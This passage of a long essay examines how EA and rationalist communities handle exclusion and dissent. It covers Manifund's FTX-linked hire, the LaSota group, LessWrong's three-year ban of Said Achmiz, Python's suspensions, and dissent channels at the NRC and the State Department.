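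Repayment is a concrete remedy, and other organisations had differed in how much they returned. *Habryka's quick takes* notes that Effective Ventures' American charity asked a court to approve a settlement returning everything it had received from FTX in 2022, about $22.5 million. Lightcone, by Chen's account, returned about $1.7 million of $4.2 million. Manifund had only about $400,000 in uncommitted funds, enough for three to six months, so Chen was considering a large personal donation from the roughly $1.6 million in assets that he and his wife could readily sell. He was open to a remedy that would let Manifund work with Ellison in a role the community endorsed. But he worried that most people would refuse to work with Manifund even if it returned the full amount, and he set up a poll to find out.

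Repaying the estate would help FTX's victims and show that Manifund was willing to bear a cost. It would provide little evidence about whether Ellison should handle charitable money, since she did not owe that debt and Chen would be paying it.

One critic saw a pattern and compared the hire with Chen's earlier Manifest invitation to Richard Hanania, a writer whose past racist articles had caused an outcry. Chen answered that he felt somewhat vindicated because Hanania had since supported EA causes and spoken against racism, though Chen claimed little credit for the change. This is one case, picked by Chen, and Hanania might have changed his views anyway.

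The argument was still unresolved in late November 2026. Chen had said in the autumn that the lawsuit could go on for months and that the outcome depended partly on Ellison's plans. On 23 November, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) still described her as a recent hire, and Manifund had not shut down. Chen's proposed court would not have helped much in this case, because nobody disputed the facts.

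Some evidence on how people return after wrongdoing comes from criminal justice. The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in 1989 that shame reduces crime when a community condemns the act and then takes the offender back, and increases it when the community treats the offender as permanently bad. Researchers in Canberra tested a version of this by randomly sending some offenders to a meeting with their victims and families instead of to court. Young violent offenders who went to the meetings committed fewer offences afterwards than those who went to court, but drink-drivers committed slightly more. So a well-run return can work for some people, though the experiment doesn't show whether they should get their old responsibilities back.

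### The group around Ziz LaSota

Exclusion can also push people together. Ziz LaSota, a blogger, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area around 2016 and went to events run by CFAR. LaSota came to believe that CFAR and MIRI were corrupt and wrote long posts saying so. LaSota also gathered a few followers who shared strict veganism and an unusual theory of the mind. On 15 November 2019, LaSota and three others, in masks and robes, blocked the way into a CFAR alumni reunion in the woods north of San Francisco. They handed out leaflets accusing the organisations of covering up sexual misconduct and mistreating transgender women. Police arrested all four, who later sued over their treatment in custody.

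The group split from the organisations around this time. CFAR and others kept the group away from their events, and rationalists circulated warnings about it online. Its members lived on boats and then in vehicles on rented land in Vallejo, California.

In November 2022 their landlord, Curtis Lind, was trying to evict them when, according to prosecutors, tenants attacked him with a sword and knives. He lost an eye and shot dead one of the tenants, a member of the group. On December 31 someone shot and killed a couple in Pennsylvania whose daughter belonged to LaSota's circle. The daughter has denied killing them. In January 2025 a man stabbed Lind to death, to stop him testifying, prosecutors say. Three days later a US Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and another member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont.

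Police in Maryland arrested LaSota in February 2025. State and federal prosecutors then charged LaSota with trespassing and with drug and gun offenses, but not with any of the killings. In August 2025 a federal grand jury indicted the surviving suspect in the Vermont shootout for Maland's murder, and prosecutors said they would seek the death penalty. The defendants in the Vermont case and the Lind murder case pleaded not guilty, and neither case had gone to trial by late 2025.

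The order of events only partly supports the view that being excluded by the rationalists led some unstable people to kill. The violence came after the break, but LaSota was already hostile to CFAR and MIRI and accusing them before it, and the masked protest was one of the reasons to keep the group away. Several people whom prosecutors connect with the later killings joined after 2019, so no rationalist organisation had excluded them. None of the people killed worked for the organisations that had excluded the group. The group also faced an eviction, a criminal case and poor housing, and had its own ideas about when violence was justified. Any of these might have mattered more than the exclusion.

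There is also nothing to compare this case with. Communities exclude people every year, and almost none of those people kill anyone, but the few killers become famous. To learn whether exclusion raises the risk, a researcher would need to follow both the people and small groups that communities excluded and those they considered excluding but kept. This group was also more dangerous to tolerate than most, so keeping it in the community might have exposed more people to it.

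Laboratory research gives some reason for concern. In 2018 the psychologists Andrew Hales and Kipling Williams reported that people who had just been left out of a simple computer ball game were more open to an extreme group than people who had been included. But being ignored by strangers for a few minutes is much less severe than losing one's friends and home, and the participants only expressed interest in the group; they did not join it.

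When hosts have to exclude a whole group, members who think all their former friends have rejected them have only that group to go back to. Hosts can address this without letting anyone dangerous back in. They can bar people for what each has done, so that a newcomer who has only read the leader's blog is not excluded with the rest. They can also name one person, outside the organisation involved in the dispute, whom members can contact if they want to leave the group.

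## Moderating persistent critics on a forum

Forum moderators often face a milder version of the decision to exclude someone. A member breaks no clear rule and threatens nobody, but other members find his criticism so tiring that they stop writing. Moderators have to weigh the risk of losing the people he criticises against the risk of losing the person most likely to catch the group's mistakes.

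### From a downvote to a ban

LessWrong's users vote comments up and down, and can separately mark whether they agree. A user's votes count for more as their karma, the total score of what they have written, grows, and a moderator's strong vote can move a comment by ten points. The software limits how often people can comment if readers have voted down their recent comments. Since 2018, authors have also been able to moderate their own comment sections. Anyone with 50 karma can bar another user from commenting on their personal blog posts, and anyone with 2,000 can do the same on their front-page posts. Moderators can warn users, limit how much they comment or ban them.

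These tools differ in how much of a critic's writing they keep from readers. Readers can still open a heavily downvoted comment. A rate limit makes a critic choose his best objections. If an author bars him from commenting on their posts, he can publish the objection elsewhere on the site, but fewer of the author's readers will see it. A site-wide ban stops him from writing or voting on the site at all.

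The EA Forum grew out of the same software and has similar voting. Its moderators explain warnings and bans in public comments, and since 2023 its front page has kept posts about the EA community in a separate section so that quarrels don't crowd out research. CEA cut the Forum team from about five to two in 2025, and in 2026 it had the equivalent of just over one and a half full-time staff, including engineers. The person who ran the Forum until 2026 thought its hands-off moderation no longer worked, because she no longer trusted the community to correct itself. She also found that drama drew the most engagement and produced the worst discussions. Engagement was one of the team's main measures of success, so a quarrel could make the Forum appear to be doing well.

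A small team at Lightcone runs LessWrong alongside other projects. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) sought about $2 million for the coming year, mostly for LessWrong and related work. Neither forum has much staff time for one difficult user.

### Years of warnings to Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz has written more than 4,500 comments on LessWrong since 2010. He also built a website that hosts the community's founding essays and helps run GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong. Many of his comments asked an author for a definition or an example, sometimes in a single word. Moderators argued with him about this for most of a decade.

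| When | What happened | Length of the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A moderator told him to change or face a ban. He said he would rather leave, but he neither changed nor left, and nobody banned him | Mostly private |
| 2018 | Ben Pace officially warned him for asking authors to do far more work than he did | 32,000 words |
| About six years before the ban | Oliver Habryka wrote some 40 comments arguing that his style was corroding the site | 35,000 words |
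| 2023 | After a conflict with another user, moderators limited him to three comments per post per week for three months | 64,000 words |
| Summer 2025 | An author barred him, Achmiz objected on his own page, and a wider argument began over whether authors should have that power | 61,000 words |

The four public discussions come to about 192,000 words. Habryka estimated that he spent around 100 hours of his own time in almost every year. For comparison, 100 hours is nearly 4 per cent of the EA Forum's current staff time for a year.

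The other user in the 2023 conflict was Duncan Sabien, an essayist who wanted much stricter standards of debate. Raymond Arnold, a moderator, announced in *Preliminary Verdict (but not “operationalization” of verdict)* (2023) that neither man could return until he had credibly promised to change, accepted a technical limit or agreed not to comment on other people's posts. Arnold thought both obeyed the rules they were given, but that each was trying to be a good citizen "in another country", one that the moderators did not want to build.

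Arnold also noticed a problem with letting authors bar people. Sabien had barred one of his main opponents from commenting on his proposal for how everyone on LessWrong should argue. He then published an essay that many readers took to be about Achmiz, who couldn't answer it there. Arnold thought everyone should be able to comment on posts meant to change the site's norms. This seems right, because barring a critic from a debate about the rules can affect every discussion on the site, not only the one he is barred from.

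### Habryka's case for a ban

Habryka announced a three-year ban in August 2025, in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. He described two ways a forum decays. In what he called the sneer attractor, people mock others without saying exactly what is wrong, so readers with different objections feel that they all agree. They aren't building anything together and have little reason to make their criticism useful. In the LinkedIn attractor, members praise one another because each gains from the other's protection, which harms outsiders trying to work out whom to trust.

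He accepted that Achmiz had helped to protect LessWrong from empty praise, and said he cared about the principle "You do not own your reputation." But he was more worried about sneering, and thought Achmiz pushed the site towards it.

According to Habryka, the trouble usually began when Achmiz asked a short question that seemed to imply the author had done something wrong. The author wrote a long answer, Achmiz dismissed it, and the author tried again. If anyone objected to the implied judgement, Achmiz denied making one. The author eventually gave up, believing that many readers shared Achmiz's low opinion.

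Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, ten comments written in an hour create five hours of work for other people. The critic can also stop whenever he likes, while an author who stops may seem to have no answer. Habryka compared this to knocking a website offline by flooding it with requests, though he thought the ratio was harmless among people who trusted each other.

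Habryka also worried about votes. Many people vote on the first comment in a thread, and they usually vote a question up. Fewer people vote on each further reply, and he thought that about three replies down, almost all the votes came from moderators and a handful of very active users who took an interest in Achmiz. An author would see his own replies voted down and conclude that the whole site was against him. Habryka said he wasn't confident about this, and he doesn't look at individual votes except to investigate abuse.

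In the discussion under Habryka's announcement, a comment by Achmiz stood at minus 18. Achmiz said two moderators had each taken off ten points. If he was right, it would otherwise have stood at about plus 2. Neither score is good evidence of what LessWrong's readers thought, which supports Habryka's general point about voting, although the small group in this case was the moderators.

Habryka did not think authors could simply ignore Achmiz. In 2020 Achmiz had written that an author who does not answer a simple request for clarification should be "interpreted as ignorant". According to Habryka, most of the site disagreed, but newcomers had no way of knowing that. The moderators had encouraged authors to bar Achmiz themselves, and he then criticised those who did.

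Habryka considered asking a panel to decide, but he expected its members to put in little effort and favour whatever was easiest to defend, so he took personal responsibility for the decision. Anyone who disagreed could complain, publicly leave the site, or try to persuade Lightcone's board to replace him.

### Heavier penalties for offences that are hard to detect

Habryka also relied on an argument from the economics of crime. Suppose someone gains 10 from an offence and moderators catch him with probability *p*. To deter him, the penalty must be greater than 10/*p*, which is 20 if moderators catch half of all offences and 100 if they catch one in ten. Habryka thought veiled aggression was much harder to catch than open insults, and that it therefore needed a heavier punishment even though an insult may do more damage.

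The rule doesn't account for honest critics whom moderators mistake for offenders. Behaviour that is hard to detect is usually hard to distinguish from innocent behaviour, and a sincere request for an example can look like a sneering one. A reader raised this objection under the announcement, and the person who replied conceded that the formula had ignored such mistakes.

| Offenders caught | Honest critics wrongly punished | Penalty needed under the rule | Average cost to each honest critic |
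|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 3% | 100 | 3 |

The moderators make no more mistakes in the second row than in the first, but honest critics lose five times as much because each mistake does five times the harm. In the bottom row, the moderators also make more mistakes. If an honest person gets a benefit of 2 from writing a critical comment, it is no longer worth writing.

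The penalties in the table are also too low. Moderators may punish a critic whether he sneers or is straightforward, so a penalty deters sneering only if it exceeds 10 when multiplied by the difference between the two risks of punishment. If the risks are 10 per cent for sneering and 3 per cent for being straightforward, the penalty must exceed about 143, and straightforward critics will lose 4.3 on average. If moderators can't distinguish the two kinds of critic at all, the difference is zero and no penalty will deter sneering.

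Habryka might reply that he spent years on the case, which should have made a mistake much less likely. This is a fair point, but it means a forum needs a slow, laborious process before it can safely use the rule. Deterrence was also a weak reason for banning Achmiz in particular. He had said in 2017 that he would rather leave than change, so the ban worked by removing him, and would have done so whatever the odds of catching him. The ban's length could deter only other people, and Habryka thought very few of them behaved the same way.

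### What Achmiz said in reply

Habryka let Achmiz answer questions under the announcement for two weeks. Achmiz objected to its first paragraph, in which Habryka said he had spent years trying to get him to "understand and learn". Achmiz wrote that the two men disagreed about how to run a forum, and that treating the disagreement as his failure to learn assumed Habryka was right.

One of Habryka's examples came from the discussion of a 2018 essay by Benjamin Hoffman, which used yeast to show what a good explanation looks like. Achmiz had quoted two passages that seemed to conflict and added only "Hm." Habryka wrote that Achmiz did little of the thinking in the discussion that followed. Achmiz pointed out that he had written more than a dozen further comments, totaling almost 6,000 words.

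Habryka had also compared Achmiz to someone who keeps interrupting a mathematics seminar with easily answered questions. Achmiz replied that the comparison worked only if authors could easily answer his questions. He suggested looking up every comment in which he had asked for examples and counting how often the author had promptly given some.

Counting the questions that expose real flaws would be more useful than the five-to-one estimate, because good questions also take longer to answer than to ask. Suppose each question takes six minutes to write and half an hour to answer. If one in ten exposes a real flaw, the group spends six hours writing and answering questions for each flaw it finds. If half of them do, it spends 72 minutes. Six hours would be worthwhile to find a flaw in a plan to control advanced AI, but too long for one in an essay about yeast.

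Achmiz also doubted a footnote saying that many of the site's top authors gave him as a main reason for not posting. He wrote that not one example had turned out to be true. Habryka spent 20 minutes finding a comment in which Sabien had told Achmiz that he had kept an essay off LessWrong because of him. Habryka was annoyed because Achmiz had received that comment himself. Achmiz answered that an administrator who makes a claim about someone he is banning has to prove it, even if that person already knows it is true.

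This exchange shows most of what the dispute was about. Achmiz was right that people with power should support their claims, and he got Habryka to produce better evidence. But he had denied something he was well placed to check, and left Habryka to do the searching.

Achmiz proposed several alternatives to a ban, including a feature for ignoring users, sections of the site with different standards of rigour, and explicit rules against certain kinds of comment. Habryka replied that the announcement did contain explicit rules. One makes users partly responsible for what many readers consistently take their comments to imply, and another warns against winning arguments by outlasting everyone else. A commenter cannot tell from either rule whether asking for an example will count against him.

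### Zack Davis checks the evidence

Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts on LessWrong, defended him there in 2026 in the 18,000-word *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*. Habryka had opened his announcement with two common views of LessWrong, that it forces people to get their arguments together and that commenters tear apart points that don't matter. Davis thought a forum couldn't have the benefit without the discomfort, because people get their arguments together when someone points out the errors.

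Davis's most useful contribution was to check the claims about discouraged authors. In June 2025, Habryka had named several authors he thought Achmiz had discouraged, including Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist whose comment had turned opinion against Jessica Taylor's essay. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience of him. Habryka remembered discussing Achmiz with Alexander in about 2019, and Alexander later said he basically trusted Habryka's memory. Another author on the list had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz became a good one once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose.

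In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?*, Hoffman, who wrote the yeast essay, also denied that Achmiz was a major reason he had left. He blamed the moderators more, for their handling of a separate conflict, though he called Achmiz annoying and rude.

Davis found that Sabien was the only prominent author who had clearly kept work off the site because of Achmiz. Several others disliked dealing with Achmiz. One thought it would be good if he left, and two had preferred in 2023 to let authors bar him themselves. Arnold reported that year that seven established users had complained privately, one of whom had left over Achmiz, but outsiders cannot check these complaints. There is good evidence that many people found Achmiz unpleasant, but only weak evidence that he drove away many leading authors.

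Habryka said he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen the effects of Achmiz's commenting style himself. Davis answered that if the style threatened to kill the site, authors should have been complaining, so a shortage of complaints was evidence that it didn't.

Davis thought the estimate about effort was irrelevant. He argued that an honest author should welcome a question that exposes a flaw and can downvote a foolish one. Readers do not treat every unanswered question as a defeat, he said, and thorough answers often earn more karma than the questions that prompted them. This describes an experienced author well, but a newcomer who gets a dozen sharp questions on a first post may not know which ones the regulars would ignore.

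He also argued that the moderators already had a milder remedy, because authors could bar Achmiz from their own posts and eight had done so. Achmiz then complained about these bans elsewhere on the site, but Davis read those comments and thought a reasonable person could have written each of them. In one, Achmiz told readers that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had joined.

### The answers to Davis

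Vaniver, a member of Lightcone's board, replied under Davis's post that he had never had trouble with Achmiz's comments himself, but that a community that wants to find the truth must also keep people contributing, and so can't ignore hurt feelings. His example was the Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, which he believed succeeded partly because its members took manners seriously. Another participant added that these manners were meant to let a gentleman report that he had tried an experiment and got a different result without accusing anyone of lying.

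Vaniver acknowledged that he was relying mainly on one historian. Davis replied that he could learn little from seventeenth-century England about someone whose criticism had been improving his essays for years. He agreed that politeness matters, but he feared that people in a culture that penalizes correctness will soon stop trying to be correct. He also asked Vaniver what would happen if moderators told people who complained to downvote and move on. Davis expected a few marginal users to leave.

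Anna Salamon, the former head of CFAR, said her own experience of Achmiz had been clearly positive, and that his comments had sometimes made her feel safer in discussions she was afraid to join. She would have tried letting authors bar him from their own posts before banning him from the whole site. But she supported the moderators' authority to decide, because they had spent more time and morale than they could sustain and had looked hard for another solution.

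Salamon also suggested why reasonable people might think author-level bans were not enough. Authors might realize they wanted to ban Achmiz only after losing hours to him. Even after a ban, he could start long arguments about their work elsewhere on the site, and readers who skipped those arguments might think the work was in serious doubt. Davis answered that changing readers' minds by arguing is the purpose of a forum. Salamon agreed, but she was concerned about readers who noticed the length of the argument and never read it.

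To deal with the first of these problems, Salamon suggested that the software bar Achmiz from everyone's posts by default and let any author invite him back. Newcomers would not have to learn about him through bad experiences, and Davis could still have his work criticised in public. The change would not stop arguments on Achmiz's own page, though a rate limit there might have helped. The moderators could have tried this for a few months before imposing a three-year ban, and other forums with a similar problem still could.

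### Python's suspensions

Programmers who maintain the Python language had a similar argument about a much shorter penalty. In August 2024 Python's Steering Council, whose five members are elected by the core developers, suspended a core developer for three months on the advice of a committee that handles conduct complaints. The announcement didn't name him, but readers soon identified him as Tim Peters, who wrote the language's sorting algorithm and its best-known statement of principles.

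The council's reasons included remarks it considered offensive, such as making light of sexual harassment at work. It also objected that Peters had written 47 of the 177 posts in a discussion of new bylaws, including one bylaw that made it easier to expel honorary members. The council thought these posts had stirred up needless fear, and pointed out that 81 per cent of voters later supported the most controversial change. Peters disputed the charges.

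The 81 per cent vote is a poor argument, because a vote can't show that the losing side should have said less. Readers could at least check the number of posts, unlike an implied sneer. But Python's code of conduct doesn't limit how often a member may post, and critics wanted published rules so that people would know what was allowed. A participant in *Shedding light on a three-month suspension*, a discussion on Python's forum, argued that the suspension could not have been a way to cool the debate, because the forum's moderators do that by slowing a discussion down.

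The argument resumed in 2025 over a different contributor. In *Suspension of Franz Király*, a veteran wrote that Marc-André Lemburg, a founder of the foundation behind Python, had been proposing reforms for years without any being adopted or formally rejected. The latest would have taken the Steering Council out of what the veteran called the "ban business", and most council members had supported it in theory.

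Habryka had decided against a panel partly because he wanted members to be able to talk to a decision-maker who could change his mind on the spot. The complaint about missing dialogue in Python gives this reasoning some support. But Python's elected council can be voted out at the next election, whereas Habryka answers to Lightcone's board.

### What bans have done elsewhere

The best-known study of bans concerns two large communities that Reddit closed in 2015, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism against Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues analysed more than 100 million posts and comments and reported in 2017 that many of their users had left Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80 per cent less hate speech. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the communities they moved to, so the ban had not simply moved the problem elsewhere on the site.

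This is weak evidence about the effects of removing one critic from a forum. Reddit closed communities used by thousands of people, and the researchers could measure the harm by counting hateful words. Achmiz rarely used such words, and the two sides disagree about whether his comments did more harm than good. The main drawback of losing a critic is that the remaining users are wrong more often, which the researchers had no reason to study on Reddit.

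A 2021 study of three prominent people whom Twitter banned, including the broadcaster Alex Jones, is closer in one respect because it dealt with individuals. After the bans, Twitter users talked about them much less, and their supporters became somewhat less active and less abusive. Achmiz's supporters write long essays, so a drop in their activity would be a loss to LessWrong rather than a success.

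The most relevant evidence may come from ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people invite others to change their minds. A 2019 study compared users' behavior before and after they learned that moderators had removed one of their comments. Removal made them less likely to break the rules again immediately afterward, but the study found no other improvement in their behavior. Moderators can apparently stop a particular kind of comment much more easily than they can teach someone a new way of arguing, which fits LessWrong's experience.

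Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the Achmiz ban. One regular commenter closed their account in protest, while a former reader who had been afraid of Achmiz said they were now more likely to write. A proper test would compare how much authors who had complained about him posted in the year before the ban and the year after, and do the same for a similar group who had not complained. That would still miss changes in quality, since LessWrong could gain posts while the average post got worse.

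### Checks an outsider can run

An outsider can't easily judge whether a particular critic was worth keeping, but can look at how the moderators treated him.

Published reasons are the easiest thing to check. They should say what the person did and link to examples that hold up when someone reads the whole discussion. Habryka's announcement linked to a great deal, which let Davis find its weak points. For example, Achmiz had supposedly contributed little to the yeast discussion, but Davis found that Habryka had once praised part of it as "a great comment". Reasons also seem to help the people being moderated. A 2019 study of millions of Reddit posts found that users were less likely to have later posts removed if moderators had explained an earlier removal.

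Consistency takes more work to check. An outsider can pick a rule from the announcement, find other users who break it about as often, and see what happened to them. Habryka makes this harder by openly giving more leeway to people who help LessWrong in other ways, as Achmiz had. This policy can be sensible, but it needs scrutiny because moderators will tend to notice the contributions of people they like.

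Davis ran a check of this kind on a related decision. A user had asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka hid the post from the site's listings and moved the discussion under his own announcement, saying that he didn't want to keep reopening the argument and that merging discussions was routine. Davis searched 80 unlisted posts and found no other case in which moderators had done this to an established user who objected. The move kept the question next to the relevant evidence, but it also meant that the most awkward question about the ban appeared only beneath the moderators' own account.

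A banned user's right of reply needs to last as long as the accusations do. Achmiz had two weeks to reply, which is more than most banned users get. But when the argument resumed in 2026, he could not take part, and Davis had to quote him from private letters. A forum could let banned users post one reply in any later discussion mainly about them, with very little downside.

An outsider could check whether the moderators' critics still post by listing 20 people who opposed the ban in 2025 and 20 similar users who supported it, then counting how many of each still comment. Davis published a long post on LessWrong calling its moderators dishonest, and it stayed up. That is evidence of tolerance, although in 2025 Habryka had warned him that similar language elsewhere on the site would get him banned. Davis also no longer trusts LessWrong to keep the main copy of his general essays, so he has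 stopped publishing them only there.

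## Giving disagreement with leaders and funders a channel

When Zack Davis published 18,000 words against LessWrong's moderators, the worst they could do was ban him. But someone who says her employer or main funder has chosen the wrong plan risks her income, so she may say nothing until she resigns. A dissent channel is a formal way to disagree with a decision, with rules that guarantee an answer and forbid retaliation. It is meant to let her object earlier.

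American government agencies have run dissent channels for more than fifty years. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), written for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compares six of them and identifies two kinds. A reporting channel makes sure leaders know that somebody disagrees. A resolution channel also investigates the disagreement and reaches a conclusion. The State Department has the oldest reporting channel, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a resolution channel.

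### How the nuclear regulator handles an objection

The NRC created its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The NRC (2023) set out the steps in a directive. It has since shortened the timetable, but the directive is still a good guide to the design.

Nearly all NRC employees and contractors can object to an established technical, legal or policy position. Anyone who disagrees with a draft uses the separate non-concurrence process, and allegations of misconduct go to the inspector general. Staff therefore have to do the sorting that Ruth's director had to do with her letter.

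The objector normally has to talk to managers first. She then describes the agency's current position, explains why she thinks it is wrong, says what could happen if the agency keeps it, and proposes alternatives. A manager can submit the objection for her if she wants to hide her identity. The official who runs the programme has ten business days to screen the objection and may spend another ten trying to settle it in a meeting between the objector and the person who will decide. If they don't agree, the case continues.

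The next step is a panel, usually of three people. The objector can suggest members, one of whom normally joins. The chair can't be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss, and usually comes from another office. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the position she disputes.

Before investigating, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the dissenter to agree to it. This makes it harder for the panel to replace her question with an easier one. The panel should ignore her motives and qualifications. It has 75 business days to report.

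The head of the office that produced the disputed document usually makes the decision, within 30 business days, and must explain it well enough for an independent reader to follow. Leaving the decision to the office head is the weakest part of the design, because the office head may be defending the office's own work and isn't bound by the panel's recommendations. An employee can appeal to the NRC's most senior career official, or to the commissioners if the employee's office reports to them, but a contractor can't appeal. An NRC (2002) review had recommended adding an appeal and doing more to reduce the fear of retaliation.

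The objector may prepare her case during working hours. She still has to carry out the decision, but keeps her right to take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress.

One employee used the process to object to the NRC's position on new reactor fuel, lost, and appealed. In 2019 the executive director for operations clarified the agency's policies and thanked him, writing that his objection had led to "several important changes".

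### What happens to people who object

Few people use the process. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that from 2010 to 2018 staff filed a little over three differing opinions a year and almost 15 non-concurrences.

In a 2016 survey of people who had filed a differing opinion, every respondent said they had suffered for it, for example by losing duties or being left out of meetings. In a 2013 survey, three-quarters of respondents who had used the non-concurrence process said they had received a worse performance rating because of it. Both groups were small, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. These problems are less of a concern in a 2015 survey of the whole agency, in which 20 per cent of respondents did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

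Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three differing opinions, wrote in 2017 that managers had left him out of working groups on subjects where he was the agency's expert. He reported one denied trip as possible retaliation, but says the inspector general declined to investigate. Troy Pruett, a senior manager who had filed objections himself, quoted executives as saying that differing opinions "are nuclear bombs".

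None of this proves that managers retaliated, since people rarely give a reason for leaving a colleague off an invitation. The NRC could find out more by using Brian Martin's method to compare objectors' ratings and assignments, before and after they filed, with those of similar colleagues.

### Faster answers

Most differing opinions filed by staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days to review, against a target of 120, which can be too slow to affect the decision. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a reactor at Palo Verde in Arizona where one of two emergency generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days without it. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC agreed, and staff filed differing opinions. A 200-day review would have ended months after the reactor stopped relying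 on one generator.

In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for handling a differing opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already answered it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said the old process was slow and many of the issues raised were "not all that safety significant". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had argued that differing views should not take up disproportionate resources.

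The old timetable allowed 30 business days before a panel started work, 75 for the panel and 30 for the decision. The new limit is shorter than the first stage alone. King said reviews would be just as thorough. Two trials took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences. In a 2018 survey, most people who had used either process cared more about whether it worked than how fast it was. A two-stage process would serve both needs by giving a provisional answer within days when a decision is about to take effect and a full review for hard questions.

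Written files also let outsiders check the agency. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the NRC to provide, within 15 days, every objection that staff had filed against the current rewriting of its regulations, along with management's replies.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's channel is much simpler. It was officially created in April 1972, after disputes over the Vietnam War (Foreign Service Journal, 2023). A staff group had complained that earlier procedures did not require the department to act on a dissent.

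The State Department's Dissent Channel lets American employees send a message about foreign policy to the Policy Planning Staff in the Secretary of State's office. They normally get a reply within 60 days. No panel examines the claim, and the writer can't appeal. The channel is meant to ensure that senior officials read the message.

Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, employees have sent about five to ten messages a year. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* describes officers in the Reagan years who were afraid to use the channel. Alfred Atherton, who then ran the foreign service's personnel system, suggested that the drop in messages might be a sign of success. The number of messages can't show which explanation is right, because staff who are afraid and staff whose bosses already listen will both send few.

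Many replies only restate the policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the American embassy's strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, doesn't remember getting a formal reply. He heard much later that his argument had merit, but not enough to change the policy. In 2016, by contrast, Secretary of State John Kerry met several of the 51 people who signed a message on Syria. The Foreign Service Journal reports that some recent messages have led to new policies, but they remain classified, so outsiders can't check.

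Department rules forbid retaliation, but the known penalties for it have been light. In 1978 an employment board found that an ambassador had punished a labour officer, Arthur Purcell, for his messages. The board removed the bad ratings from Purcell's file, but the ambassador stayed in office for three more years. In the 1990s the inspector general found that the ambassador to Ireland had retaliated against two subordinates. The ambassador received a formal reprimand but kept her job. The inspector general did not substantiate the two most recent formal allegations, from 2014 and 2015.

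Leaders can also discourage dissent without punishing anybody. In 2017 more than 1,000 State Department employees signed a message against President Trump's first travel ban, and it leaked. His press secretary said they "should either get with the program or they can go". In March 2025 ten officers submitted a message opposing the dismantling of the American aid agency USAID, and The Foreign Service Journal's *Defending Development* (2026) reports that they won an award for it. The journal's account of the award includes a statement that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the message existed. Publishing even the number and subjects of messages would have made that dispute easy to resolve.

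The State Department tells employees to defend official policy in public even if they privately doubt it, and says that those who can't may consider resigning. This makes Hirschman's choice between voice and exit part of the terms of employment.

### What an AI safety organisation could copy

A small version of the NRC process would suit Ruth's objection to taking money from AI companies. She would explain it in two pages, then agree on a summary of the issues with a colleague of her choice and someone from another nonprofit. Those two would have two weeks to report. Because the director accepted the money, a board member would decide and give written reasons that all staff could read. Ruth would have to accept the decision, and the director could not mention the objection in her next review.

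The NRC also refuses to reconsider an objection it has already answered unless the objector has significant new information. The same rule would help an organisation deal with a persistent critic without judging their character, provided someone other than the original decision-maker decides whether the information is new.

Size is a bigger difficulty. The NRC had roughly 3,500 employees in the 2010s, and its two processes together handled about 18 objections a year, or about one per 190 employees. At that rate, a nonprofit with 50 staff would see one objection every four years. Staff would forget how the process worked between objections and could easily guess who had filed. The 1,100 people working full time at AI safety organisations in 2025 would file five or six a year, enough to justify one shared programme with a part-time manager and a list of trained reviewers.

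A shared programme would find impartial reviewers more easily, but its reviewers might later want a job with the organisation they reviewed or a grant from its funder. It would also have to protect research that the organisation had good reason to keep secret. A company could require reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements, as it does with outside auditors, so long as those agreements left everyone free to report a danger to a regulator.

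### Disagreeing with a funder

Employment rules don't protect someone who disagrees with a funder. A grantee has no right to another grant, and a funder doesn't have to explain why it refused one. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a refusal was fair or a punishment for disagreeing.

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied catastrophic risks at Oxford and Cambridge, released the paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that a narrow set of values, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominated research on human extinction, and that the field should give more people a say over which risks to accept. Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that they had lost sleep, friends and collaborators over the paper. She said some readers of the draft had engaged generously, while others, including senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending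 funders such as Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether the fear was justified. Critics of the draft also told them it lacked rigour, and a reviewer can sincerely believe that while worrying about money. So the episode is good evidence that some scholars were afraid, but it doesn't show that any funder punished a critic. The fear matters even if it was mistaken, because it can keep a paper from being published without the funder knowing the paper existed.

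In a Vox article in January 2023, after FTX had collapsed, Cremer said she had failed to persuade the movement to adopt any of her proposed reforms, although her paper had received 253 comments. She said William MacAskill had told her that leaders disagreed about the reforms.

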